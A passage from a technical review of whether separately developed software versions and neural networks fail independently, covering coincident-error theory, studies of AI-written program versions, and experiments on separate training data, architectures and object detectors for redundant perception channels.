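The covariance is positive if the inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B too. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative. To see what this means, take two processes that each fail with probability 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each version is still wrong on 1% of inputs, and the coincident error rate depends only on how far the two difficult tenths overlap:

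| Inputs difficult for both | Coincident error rate | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same tenth) | 0.1% | positive |
| 5% | 0.05% | positive |
| 1% | 0.01% | zero |
| None | 0% | negative |

The two versions have coincident errors in the first row and none in the last, but neither is more accurate in the last row. A diversity technique therefore has to change which inputs are difficult.

Methods can differ in quality too. The coincident error rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for two A versions and two B versions, because the average of (thetaA − thetaB)² cannot be negative. A developer who doesn't know which process is better therefore does well to use both. But a mixed pair can be worse than two versions from the better process. Suppose that on a tenth of inputs A fails with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5, and that neither fails on the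 rest. Two A versions then fail together on 0.1% of inputs, a mixed pair on 0.5%, which is five times as often, and two B versions on 2.5%.

Littlewood and colleagues describe how project managers can either let teams choose their own methods and rely on natural variation, or require them to use different methods. Teams left free to choose resemble random draws from a single process, so the variance term applies to them in full. Requiring different methods may at least reduce the covariance.

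There is some evidence that versions share fewer failures when they are developed differently. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, summarize a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of thousands of programs from a programming competition. Programmers who used different languages made different kinds of mistakes, which made pairs of programs more reliable. Another study tested each of 181 reported bugs from four database products on the other products. Only four of the bugs affected two products, and none affected more. This is encouraging for software from separate companies, although reported bugs are weak evidence of how often the products fail together in normal use.

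Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from the 1986 data and the competition programs that a second version typically reduces failures by a factor of ten to a hundred.

### AI systems as the programmers

Writing the same program several times used to be expensive, which confined N-version programming to a few industries. Coding agents, AI systems that can write, test and correct programs, have made it cheap. Two studies in 2026 used AI-written programs to re-examine whether separately written versions fail independently.

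*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the 1986 experiment with the original specification. The researchers combined five agent systems with 23 language models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which produced 69 versions. The 200 acceptance tests were passed by 48 of them. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently.

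That is 3.7 times the expected number, a smaller excess than the tenfold one in 1986, but one very poor version inflated the expected number. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within single languages, the excess ranged from about 17-fold in Python to 155-fold in Pascal.

Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can cover them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. Another condition caused trouble because the specification was unclear about which angle to compare.

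Versions often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different agents. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 55% for pairs from different agent systems and 65% for pairs from the same system.

The researchers then tried every group of three versions with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Much of this gain came from outvoting the one poor version, which alone accounts for 218 of the 387. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Voting protected well against an unusually bad version, but it could not correct a mistake that most of the group had made.

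*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers many more tasks. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of solutions that failed three basic tests. They then compared the remaining solutions that contained errors, using ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

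About 66% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The average overlap score was 2.04, which corresponds to a rho of roughly 0.7 if all ten tests counted towards it. That rho is very high, partly because it excludes solutions that passed every test. On the unusual inputs, the score rose to 3.39. Some of that increase comes from having more tests, since the same rho then gives a higher score, but the share of significantly correlated pairs also rose, to 72%.

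To measure what voting gained, the researchers counted how often a solution passed every test for its problem. Single solutions did so 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. They also calculated how much voting would have gained if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain the groups achieved:

| What the versions in a group had in common | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
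|---|---|---|
| Same language model | 27% | 24% |
| Different language models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Even so, no combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 98%, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. As in the A and B example above, adding a weaker version lowered reliability more than its differences raised it.

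The researchers also examined roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Different failures on a short test may therefore still come from one misconception, and a longer test could show more overlap between the failures.

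### Separate teams for neural networks

Neural networks also have a difficulty function. For a pedestrian detector, theta(x) is the chance that a network from a particular team misses the person in image x. The team's process includes its choice of images, labelling rules, software tools and architecture, and the random starting weights. Separate teams can make all of these choices differently. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend varying the development platform, architecture and training data, and having a separate team test each network.

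Labelling rules are one choice that could change which inputs are difficult. One team might label anyone whose head is visible as a pedestrian, while another requires half the body. Their networks would probably differ on people behind parked cars. If the customer gives both teams the same labelling manual, that difference disappears, and an omission in the manual can affect both networks. Collecting separate images would not correct the omission, since both teams would still label them by the same rule.

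Teams may also start from the same public dataset or pretrained network (one that someone else has trained and the team only adapts) without realising it. Bloomfield and colleagues found an error in one such network, YOLO, the off-the-shelf object detector in their golf cart. In the laboratory, they placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, and YOLO often classified the whole panel as a bed. They thought the likely cause was the blank white space around the car, because YOLO had been trained on pictures with different surroundings. If two teams had each built a channel on YOLO, both channels could have made the same error.

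Some difficulty comes from the task itself. A distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels in a camera image, whichever team trains the network.

Separate development also has drawbacks. In one industrial project that Baudry and Monperrus describe, a second version increased the work by 25% to 134%, depending on the stage of development. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers find errors in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version. Similarly, perception teams that discuss unclear labels with each other may correct a common mistake or spread one.

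None of these studies measured coincident errors between neural networks that separate teams built for the same perception task. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence and to use experimental data where possible, but give no figure for such networks.

The closest evidence is probably the study of generated code, because its programmers were neural networks trained by several organizations. Groups of three achieved 27% of the possible gain when they used one model and 44% when they used several, so separate development helped but left most of the shared failures in place. But these were general-purpose language models, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* warns may share training text and ancestry. Two teams with private driving data might share less, but they would still face the same difficult scenes.

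This is easier to measure for networks than for conventional software, because retraining a network takes far less work than rewriting a program. Each team could train ten networks, for example, and run them all on the same labelled images. The share of a team's networks that fail on an image estimates theta for that image, and comparing the two teams' estimates across all images gives the covariance. If each team keeps its training images and labels fixed and changes only the starting weights, the result applies only to those two teams' choices. A general result about separate teams would require many teams, as it did in 1986.

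## Does training on separate data reduce coincident errors?

A network may memorise wrong labels in its training set and repeat the mistakes on similar images. Separate training sets might keep two channels from sharing these mistakes, or gaps such as too few images of people with umbrellas.

### What separate data can remove

Suppose a developer draws training sets at random from a large pool of images. A network's chance of failing on a given test image may depend on which set it trained on. If two networks train on the same set, the probability that both fail on that image is the average, over possible training sets, of the square of that chance. If each network trains on its own set, the probability is the square of the average chance. The second probability is lower by the variance of the failure chance across training sets, by the same arithmetic as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

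With training sets of equal size, separate data can therefore only help on average, but it removes only the coincident errors that depend on the luck of the draw. As an invented example, suppose half of all possible training sets contain too few umbrellas. A network misses a certain person under an umbrella with probability 90% if it trained on one of these sets and 10% otherwise. The first row below shows this case, and the other two show cases in which the training set makes no difference:

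| Test image | One network fails | Both fail, same training set | Both fail, separate training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rare in half of the training sets | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| Umbrella, missing from the whole pool | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Person too far away for any network to do better than guess | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Training two networks on separate data can keep one labeller's mistakes from affecting both. But if the labellers all follow the same manual, a bad rule in it can still cause errors in both networks.

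### Halves, bootstrap samples, regions and new collections

The simplest way to separate data is to split one pool into random halves. The halves share no images, but they come from the same cameras, places and labellers, and each network trains on only half the data.

A bootstrap sample has as many images as the original training set, but they are drawn at random with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* points out that only about 63% of the original images appear at least once. Each network therefore loses more than a third of the images, yet two networks' training sets still overlap heavily, because about 63% of the images in one are also in the other.

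A developer can also divide the pool by place or condition, such as by training one detector on daytime images and the other on night-time ones. Unlike a random split, this changes which inputs are difficult for each network. But at night the car then depends mostly on one detector, since the other was not trained on night-time images. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) examines the related case of several parties training networks on data they cannot share. A network trained on narrow data could do much worse when the inputs changed, and combining the parties' networks gave some protection.

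Data collected independently, with other cameras and other labelling rules, can fill gaps in the original pool, but it costs the most.

### Data, architecture and initialiser in all combinations

Gottschalk and colleagues compared training on separate data with two other ways of making a pair of networks differ. They used two sets of small images: 26 classes of handwritten letters from EMNIST, and the ten classes of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They had 60,000 training images available for EMNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and reserved a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images for validation.

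The basic network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer that chose the class. The researchers varied the architecture by giving one network in each pair a third convolutional layer, and varied the data by splitting the training images into two sets with no overlap. They also varied the initialiser, the rule for drawing a network's random starting weights. They trained pairs in all eight combinations of these changes, ten times each.

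The paper gives each combination's error correlation and average accuracy. The "both wrong" columns below are calculated from those figures with the correlation formula, assuming the two networks in a pair are equally accurate, and do not appear in the paper.

| What differed | EMNIST rho | EMNIST accuracy | EMNIST both wrong | CIFAR-10 rho | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
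| Nothing | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Initialiser | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.2% | 22.6% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.7% |
| Architecture, initialiser | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| Data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26.3% |
| Data, initialiser | 0.58 | 89.8% | 6.4% | 0.65 | 66.1% | 26.1% |
| Data, architecture | 0.57 | 89.7% | 6.3% | 0.66 | 66.3% | 26.1% |
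| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% |

Only training on separate data noticeably lowered the correlation, but the other two changes were mild. The two initialisers draw weights with the same spread and differ only in the shape of the distribution, and adding one layer leaves most of the architecture unchanged.

The lower correlation did not reduce coincident errors. On EMNIST, the loss of accuracy offset the lower correlation almost exactly (the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are within the rounding of rho). On CIFAR-10, coincident errors became more common. Training on separate data also raised the chance that at least one network was wrong, from about 11% to 14% on EMNIST and from 33% to 42% on CIFAR-10, so a system using these networks would have more disagreements to resolve.

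Splitting the data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six points, while the results of repeated runs varied by less than one. This is odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the training data, so that networks sharing data would not have twice as much as networks trained on separate data. If so, splitting should hardly have changed accuracy, since one random half is about as good as another. They do not explain the fall.

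If the same-data pairs used all the images, the table compares the two options a developer has, giving both networks all the images or giving each a different half, and splitting did not help. If every network had only half, something else lowered the accuracy, and separate data might do better without it. With rho at its lower value and accuracy unchanged, the gain would be small. Both networks would be wrong on about 5.4% of EMNIST images instead of 6.5%, and on 21% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 22%.

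### Shared errors on confident answers

Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether difficulty explains the correlation. If two networks fail together only because some images are harder than others, their errors should be independent among images of equal difficulty. As a stand-in for difficulty they used softmax entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads it over many. They added up the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images into eight equal bins, from the most confident answers to the least:

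| Bin | EMNIST rho, same data | EMNIST rho, separate data | CIFAR-10 rho, same data | CIFAR-10 rho, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 8 (least confident) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

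Correlation was lowest where the networks were least confident, but even there statistical tests rejected independence. Difficulty could still explain the correlation, because entropy measures difficulty only roughly. A hard image can make both networks confidently wrong, which puts it in the same bin as easy images. Sorting by confidence also raises the correlation in the most confident bins almost automatically, because two very confident networks usually give the same answer and so are right or wrong together.

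Still, those bins contain the errors that would worry a safety engineer most, because two channels that were confidently wrong together on a road would give no sign of a problem. When both EMNIST networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too, and training them on separate data made almost no difference. Wrong test labels and letters that look alike, such as a handwritten "l" and "i", probably account for many of these cases.

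### Separate data at equal accuracy

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained groups of two or three models on credit records or US census data. The models in a group either shared one sample of n people or each had a separate sample of n people, so the amount of data per model stayed the same. They predicted different things about the same person, such as employment and health insurance status, so they were not redundant channels, but the researchers counted how often every model in a group was wrong about the same person.

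Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, as expected with equal amounts of data. Separate samples usually led to fewer joint failures, both for small neural networks and for three other kinds of model. There were exceptions, including some in which separate samples led to more joint failures. The advantage disappeared as the samples grew, which fits the variance argument, because models trained on large random samples from the same population learn nearly the same thing.

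The effect also looks small for larger networks. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers either on separate halves of a dataset or on the same images with different starting weights or a different image order. Pairs trained on separate halves typically disagreed on 1.0 to 1.1 times as many test images as a single network got wrong. For pairs trained on the same images, the ratio was about 0.8 to 1.0.

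Those figures set a minimum for coincident errors. If two networks have the same error rate, the fraction of inputs that both get wrong is at least that error rate minus half their disagreement rate. So each network shared at least 45% to 50% of its errors with its partner when the two were trained on separate halves of the data, and at least 50% to 60% when they were trained on the same data.

One reason for the small difference is that training is random anyway. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much networks' predicted probabilities vary with the training data and how much with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They imitated new training sets by randomly varying how much each existing example counted. On CIFAR-10, the data caused only 11% as much variation as the seed. The figure was 30% for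 ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, and 37% for news articles. It was highest, at 66%, for a set of 900 skin images, where they trained only two small layers on top of an already trained network, which left less for the seed to change. These figures measure variation in outputs rather than errors, but they suggest that new seeds already provide much of the variety that new samples would.

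### What a smaller share of the data costs

Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019), in *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, directly compared training on full and divided data. They trained three or five networks to read handwritten digits, using either all 60,000 training images or a random third or fifth of them for each network. They then combined the networks' outputs by majority vote.

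| Networks | Images per network | Errors, average single network | Errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60,000 | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1.25% | 1.05% |
| 5 | 60,000 | 0.76% | 0.64% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 1.48% | 1.27% |

With three networks, voting removed a slightly larger fraction of errors when each network was trained on its own subset of the images. But three networks each trained on a third of the images did worse together than one network trained on all of them. Proenza and colleagues did not report how often all the networks were wrong at once, so the result might be different for a system that needs only one correct channel.

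Bootstrap samples have a similar drawback. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports that in eight regression tasks (predicting a number instead of a class), ordinary bootstrapping raised the typical error by 3% to 38% compared with giving every network all the data, and attributes this to each network having less data. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, suspected the same cause, but after they adjusted for the number of distinct examples, bootstrapped networks still showed no benefit over simpler ensembles. The missing data is therefore not the whole problem, and the resampling itself seems to add little.

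Training on different data does help in some cases. Dwaracherla et al., in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, found that bootstrapping improves uncertainty estimates when some inputs are much noisier than others. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) describes atomic simulation networks in which several output layers share the rest of the network. Training the output layers on disjoint data made them more diverse and reduced their common bias, but accuracy could drop sharply if the dataset was already very small.

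Results for generative models agree with the digit experiment. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tested groups of five image generators trained on different subsets of CIFAR-10. These groups were more diverse but produced worse images than one generator trained on the whole dataset, and groups whose subsets didn't overlap did worst. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) instead trained every language model in an ensemble repeatedly on the same limited text. With 4 billion tokens (word fragments), this outperformed standard training on 73 billion. When data is scarce, giving all of it to every network seems hard to beat on accuracy.

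### Separately trained large models

Large language models from different companies are the closest thing to a test of training on independently collected data, although the companies also use different architectures and training methods, and much of their text comes from the same web. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more correlated errors, so separate development helped. But more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

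Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that lowering the correlation between models can do little to reduce the errors they share. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers called probes to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered rho from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, rho fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would gain far more by choosing a good pair than by choosing models from different families.

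A larger difference in training may reduce overlap in errors more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared large language models with RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, on sorting documents into categories. When two large models were compared, both were wrong on an average of 52% of the documents that at least one of them got wrong. For RoBERTa and a large model, the figure was 24% or 27%, depending on the task. The paper suggests that the large models make similar errors because they learned from similar data, while RoBERTa relied more on the examples for the task. Part of the gap could come from unequal accuracy, since a model with many more errors than its partner cannot share most of them.

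If two channels start from the same pretrained network, using separate data only in the last step of training may make little difference. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained language models together, then continued training each with the data in a different order. The longer they had trained together, the less their predictions differed afterwards. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges built from the same base model with different seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

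But a shared starting point can also help. Bommasani and colleagues trained networks to recognise earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some networks learned from these photographs alone, while others started from CLIP, a network pre-trained on a huge collection of images and captions. Relative to chance, the networks trained only on the photographs failed together more often than those that started from CLIP. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspected that the broad pre-training had kept the networks from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, it had the effect intended for separate data without requiring the data to be divided.

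### When splitting is worth its cost

Accurate channels fail together at roughly rho times the error rate of one channel, so splitting the data reduces coincident errors only if it lowers rho by a larger factor than it raises the error rate. In the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, rho fell by a factor of 1.22 on EMNIST and the error rate rose by a factor of 1.17, which left almost no gain once the small independent term was included. On CIFAR-10, rho fell by a factor of 1.11 and the error rate rose by a factor of 1.22. Before committing to a design, a developer can estimate both factors by training one pair of channels on the whole pool and another on separate halves, then testing both pairs on the same images.

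It is hard to say at what dataset size training on random halves would clearly help. Two halves of a small dataset differ more, but losing half the data hurts each network badly. As the dataset grows, that loss matters less, but the halves become so alike that splitting the data has little benefit.

Separate data makes more sense when no channel loses training data as a result. If a company buys a new set of road images from another region, it could give them to only one detector and leave the other's training set unchanged. It could also train both detectors on all the images but give each detector labels from a different firm, with each firm following its own manual. That doubles the labelling bill, but a mistake in one manual affects only one detector.

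Splitting the data can also protect against faults in it. If a supplier delivers images with corrupted labels, two channels trained on separate data will not both learn from them. Such an event may be too rare to affect the coincident error rate on an ordinary test set, so a developer would have to estimate its likelihood some other way and decide how much everyday accuracy to give up for the protection.

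## Do different architectures and training methods make different mistakes?

Two detectors with different inductive biases tend to learn different rules from the same training images, so they could fail on different people.

Convolutional networks and transformers are the usual example of architectures that may make different mistakes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its first layers respond only to neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can relate any two of them from its first layer onward. If a parked car hides all but a pedestrian's head and feet, a transformer might connect the two more easily. A convolutional network might do better with a person whose jacket has a distinctive texture.

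There are also reasons to expect both networks to make the same mistakes. They minimize the same loss on the same images, so training pushes both toward the features that best predict the labels. The architecture affects how easily a network learns a feature, but with enough data and training, both may learn most of the useful ones. Some images also contain too little information for any network to classify them reliably, and others have wrong labels.

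These hopeless images matter more as networks improve. Suppose every network gets the same 1% of images wrong, and each of two networks also gets another 4% wrong, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on about 1.2% of images, and the error correlation, rho, is 0.19. If better training cuts each network's own errors to 0.5%, both are wrong on 1.0% of images and rho rises to 0.66. Rho rises because the hopeless images now make up most of each network's errors, even though the networks work no more alike than before.

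### Early evidence that networks fail alike

The first large comparisons found that networks' mistakes overlap a lot. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, where the task is to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Averaged over all pairs, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.6.

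Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured the share of images that the weaker classifier in a pair got right and the stronger one got wrong. It was below 9% in every pair and below 5% in about three quarters of them, and it was smaller when the gap in accuracy was wider. If two networks with error rates of 24% and 30% made independent errors, the share would be about 17%.

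Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks on altered pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Networks from the same family had more similar errors on average, but the highest kappa, 0.79, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. The researchers warned that networks with such similar errors might make poor ensembles.

The images alone did not cause this overlap. On one set of 1,280 images, which gave each object the texture of a different one, kappa was 0.71 between two networks, 0.33 between two people, and about 0.07 between a person and a network. So a very different way of recognising objects produced nearly independent errors, at least on these artificial images.

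However, Geirhos and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet, and the 66 classifiers were also standard ImageNet models. These results therefore don't show what would happen if the training method changed as well as the architecture.

### Eighty-two ImageNet models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested this by comparing each of 82 models with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. They sorted the pairs by how much the training differed. From smallest to largest, the differences were a new random start, different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), different architectures, different training objectives and different large datasets.

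The main analysis included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that a large difference in accuracy could not explain the results. Error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of two networks gets wrong, rose on average with each step up in how differently the networks were trained, from 8.5% for networks that differed only in their random initialization to as much as 23% for networks trained on different datasets.

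The table shows ten of the networks paired with ResNet-50 in the paper. The "both wrong" and rho columns were calculated from the paper's published figures, assuming 76.5% accuracy for ResNet-50, and are not in the paper itself. The last column gives the accuracy after averaging the two networks' outputs.

| Partner for ResNet-50 | Partner's accuracy | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Rho | Accuracy together |
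|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new random start | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, softened training labels | 76.2% | 9.1% | 19.1% | 0.75 | 77.4% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 75.6% | 10.8% | 18.6% | 0.71 | 77.7% |
| Inception-V3 (convolutional) | 77.4% | 12.7% | 16.7% | 0.64 | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 74.6% | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR (different objective) | 75.6% | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
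| ViT-S/16 (transformer, more labelled data) | 77.9% | 12.5% | 16.6% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
| CLIP-S, fitted to ImageNet labels | 75.7% | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L, not fitted | 76.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% | 0.40 | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, not fitted | 75.5% | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

Changing only the architecture helped a little. Two ResNet-50s were both wrong on 19.4% of images. Replacing one of them with each of 17 other architectures lowered this to between 16.5% and 18.6%, a relative reduction of 4% to 15%. Gottschalk and colleagues got a smaller reduction from adding one layer, which changes the architecture much less.

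The transformer ViT-B/16 had the lowest correlation with ResNet-50 of the 17, as expected from their different inductive biases. But it was also less accurate than most of them, and it and ResNet-50 were both wrong on the same input slightly more often than ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, two convolutional networks. The choice between convolution and attention therefore mattered less here than one might expect from the theory.

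Pairing a ResNet-50 with ALIGN reduced shared errors the most. Both networks were wrong on 12.5% of images, about a third fewer than with two ResNet-50s. Neither network was more than 76.5% accurate alone, but together they reached 83.4%.

ALIGN and CLIP differ from ResNet-50 in training data, objective and usually architecture, so it is hard to tell which change makes their mistakes different. They learned from huge collections of captioned images by matching each image to its own caption instead of predicting a class label. The unfitted versions also did not learn from ImageNet's labels, and chose the class whose name best matched the picture.

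The partners that differed in fewer ways had much smaller effects. SimCLR had a different objective but used ImageNet's photographs, and ViT-S/16 had a different architecture and more labelled images but the usual objective. Neither brought rho below 0.6. The gain may require both new data and a new objective, or much of it may come from never having learned ImageNet's labels and their quirks. The study has too few models of each kind to tell, and its category for different objectives has only two.

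### What the differently trained networks learned

The networks trained on captions seemed to specialise. CLIP-S did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attributed this difference to the independently collected training images. Networks that differed only in architecture also had strengths and weaknesses, but these were not tied to particular classes.

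This specialisation made averaging more effective. When only one network was right, it tended to be the more confident of the two, so averaging usually kept its answer. Judging by the table, averaging gave the right answer on roughly 80% of the images that only one of ALIGN and ResNet-50 got right, compared with roughly 60% for two ResNet-50s.

The researchers also examined the networks' features, the internal measurements that the last layer uses to choose a class. They combined features from two networks, starting with the least similar, until a simple classifier reached 76% accuracy. This took about 2,300 features for two ResNet-50s, about 1,400 for networks with different architectures and only 512 for networks trained on different datasets. The two ResNet-50s needed the most features, evidently because they had learned much of the same information.

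### Difference and accuracy again

Fitting ALIGN's last layer to ImageNet's labels raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 84.7%, but also made its errors more like ResNet-50's, with rho rising from 0.37 to 0.48. The share of images that both networks got wrong still fell from 12.5% to 11.0%, because ALIGN made so many fewer errors. Choosing the version of ALIGN with the lower rho would therefore have produced a pair that failed together more often.

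A less accurate network can still be useful in a redundant pair if it is different enough from the other network. One version of CLIP was wrong on 37% of images, but it and a ResNet-50 were both wrong on only 16.8%, compared with 19.4% for two ResNet-50s. However, exactly one of CLIP and ResNet-50 was wrong on 27% of images, so a system using them would have to handle disagreements on more than a quarter of its inputs.

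Whether a weak partner helps also depends on how the system combines the outputs. The most accurate model in the study scored 90.2%, but averaging its outputs with ResNet-50's lowered accuracy to 89.0%. Even so, ResNet-50 was right on nearly 2% of images that the better model got wrong, and a system that needs only one correct channel could benefit from those.

### Five detectors or five camera positions

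A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so results for classifiers may not apply to it. Nagao and Machida tested detectors on a car driving through one town in CARLA, a driving simulator that automatically supplies the correct position of every object. They compared two ways of adding channels. One gave the same camera image to five detectors: YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD. The other gave YOLOv8n 2,000 images from each of five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of the car.

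They then combined the detections under three rules, keeping an object if any channel reported it, if at least half did, or if all did. They scored the result by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false detections. Coverage and certainty are measured here at the object level.

| Channels | Coverage | Certainty | mAP, any | mAP, at least half | mAP, all |
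|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, centre camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 detectors | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 detectors | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 detectors | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 detectors | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
| 2 positions | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.332 |
| 3 positions | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
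| 4 positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.406 | 0.394 | 0.308 |
| 5 positions | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |

Using different detectors increased coverage more than using different camera positions. Adding a second detector increased coverage as much as adding four cameras. Certainty fell in both cases because extra channels add errors of their own.

This comparison puts the cameras at a disadvantage, though, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects' positions in the centre image. A camera 60 centimetres to one side could detect a pedestrian and still be marked wrong on her position. Scored this way, YOLOv8n's mAP fell from 0.522 with the centre camera to between 0.206 and 0.243 with the outermost ones. A real car would first convert all detections to common coordinates.

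The coverage figures also have a weakness, because they count false detections as well as real objects. If one detector reports a person who isn't there and the other does not, the measure counts this as an error that the other detector covers. Suppose an image contains four pedestrians and two detectors both miss the same one. Coverage is three quarters. If the second detector also reports four people who don't exist, there are eight items to count and both detectors are wrong about only one of them. Coverage rises to seven eighths, although the car is no more likely to brake for the missed pedestrian. Some of the increase in the table could therefore come from extra false alarms, especially with the displaced cameras.

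### Which detectors complement each other

Nagao and Machida added two more YOLO versions and tested all 21 pairs of the seven detectors. Coverage was 0.84 to 0.85 for the three pairs within the YOLO family, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for most mixed pairs. This supports choosing detectors from different families.

The exceptions were the three pairs of SSD with a YOLO network, whose coverage was only 0.84 to 0.86. SSD differed more from the YOLO networks than they did from one another. Exactly one detector was right on 12% to 14% of items in these pairs, compared with 9% to 10% in pairs of YOLO networks. But SSD was the weakest of the five original detectors, with an mAP of 0.427, so much of the difference was its own extra errors.

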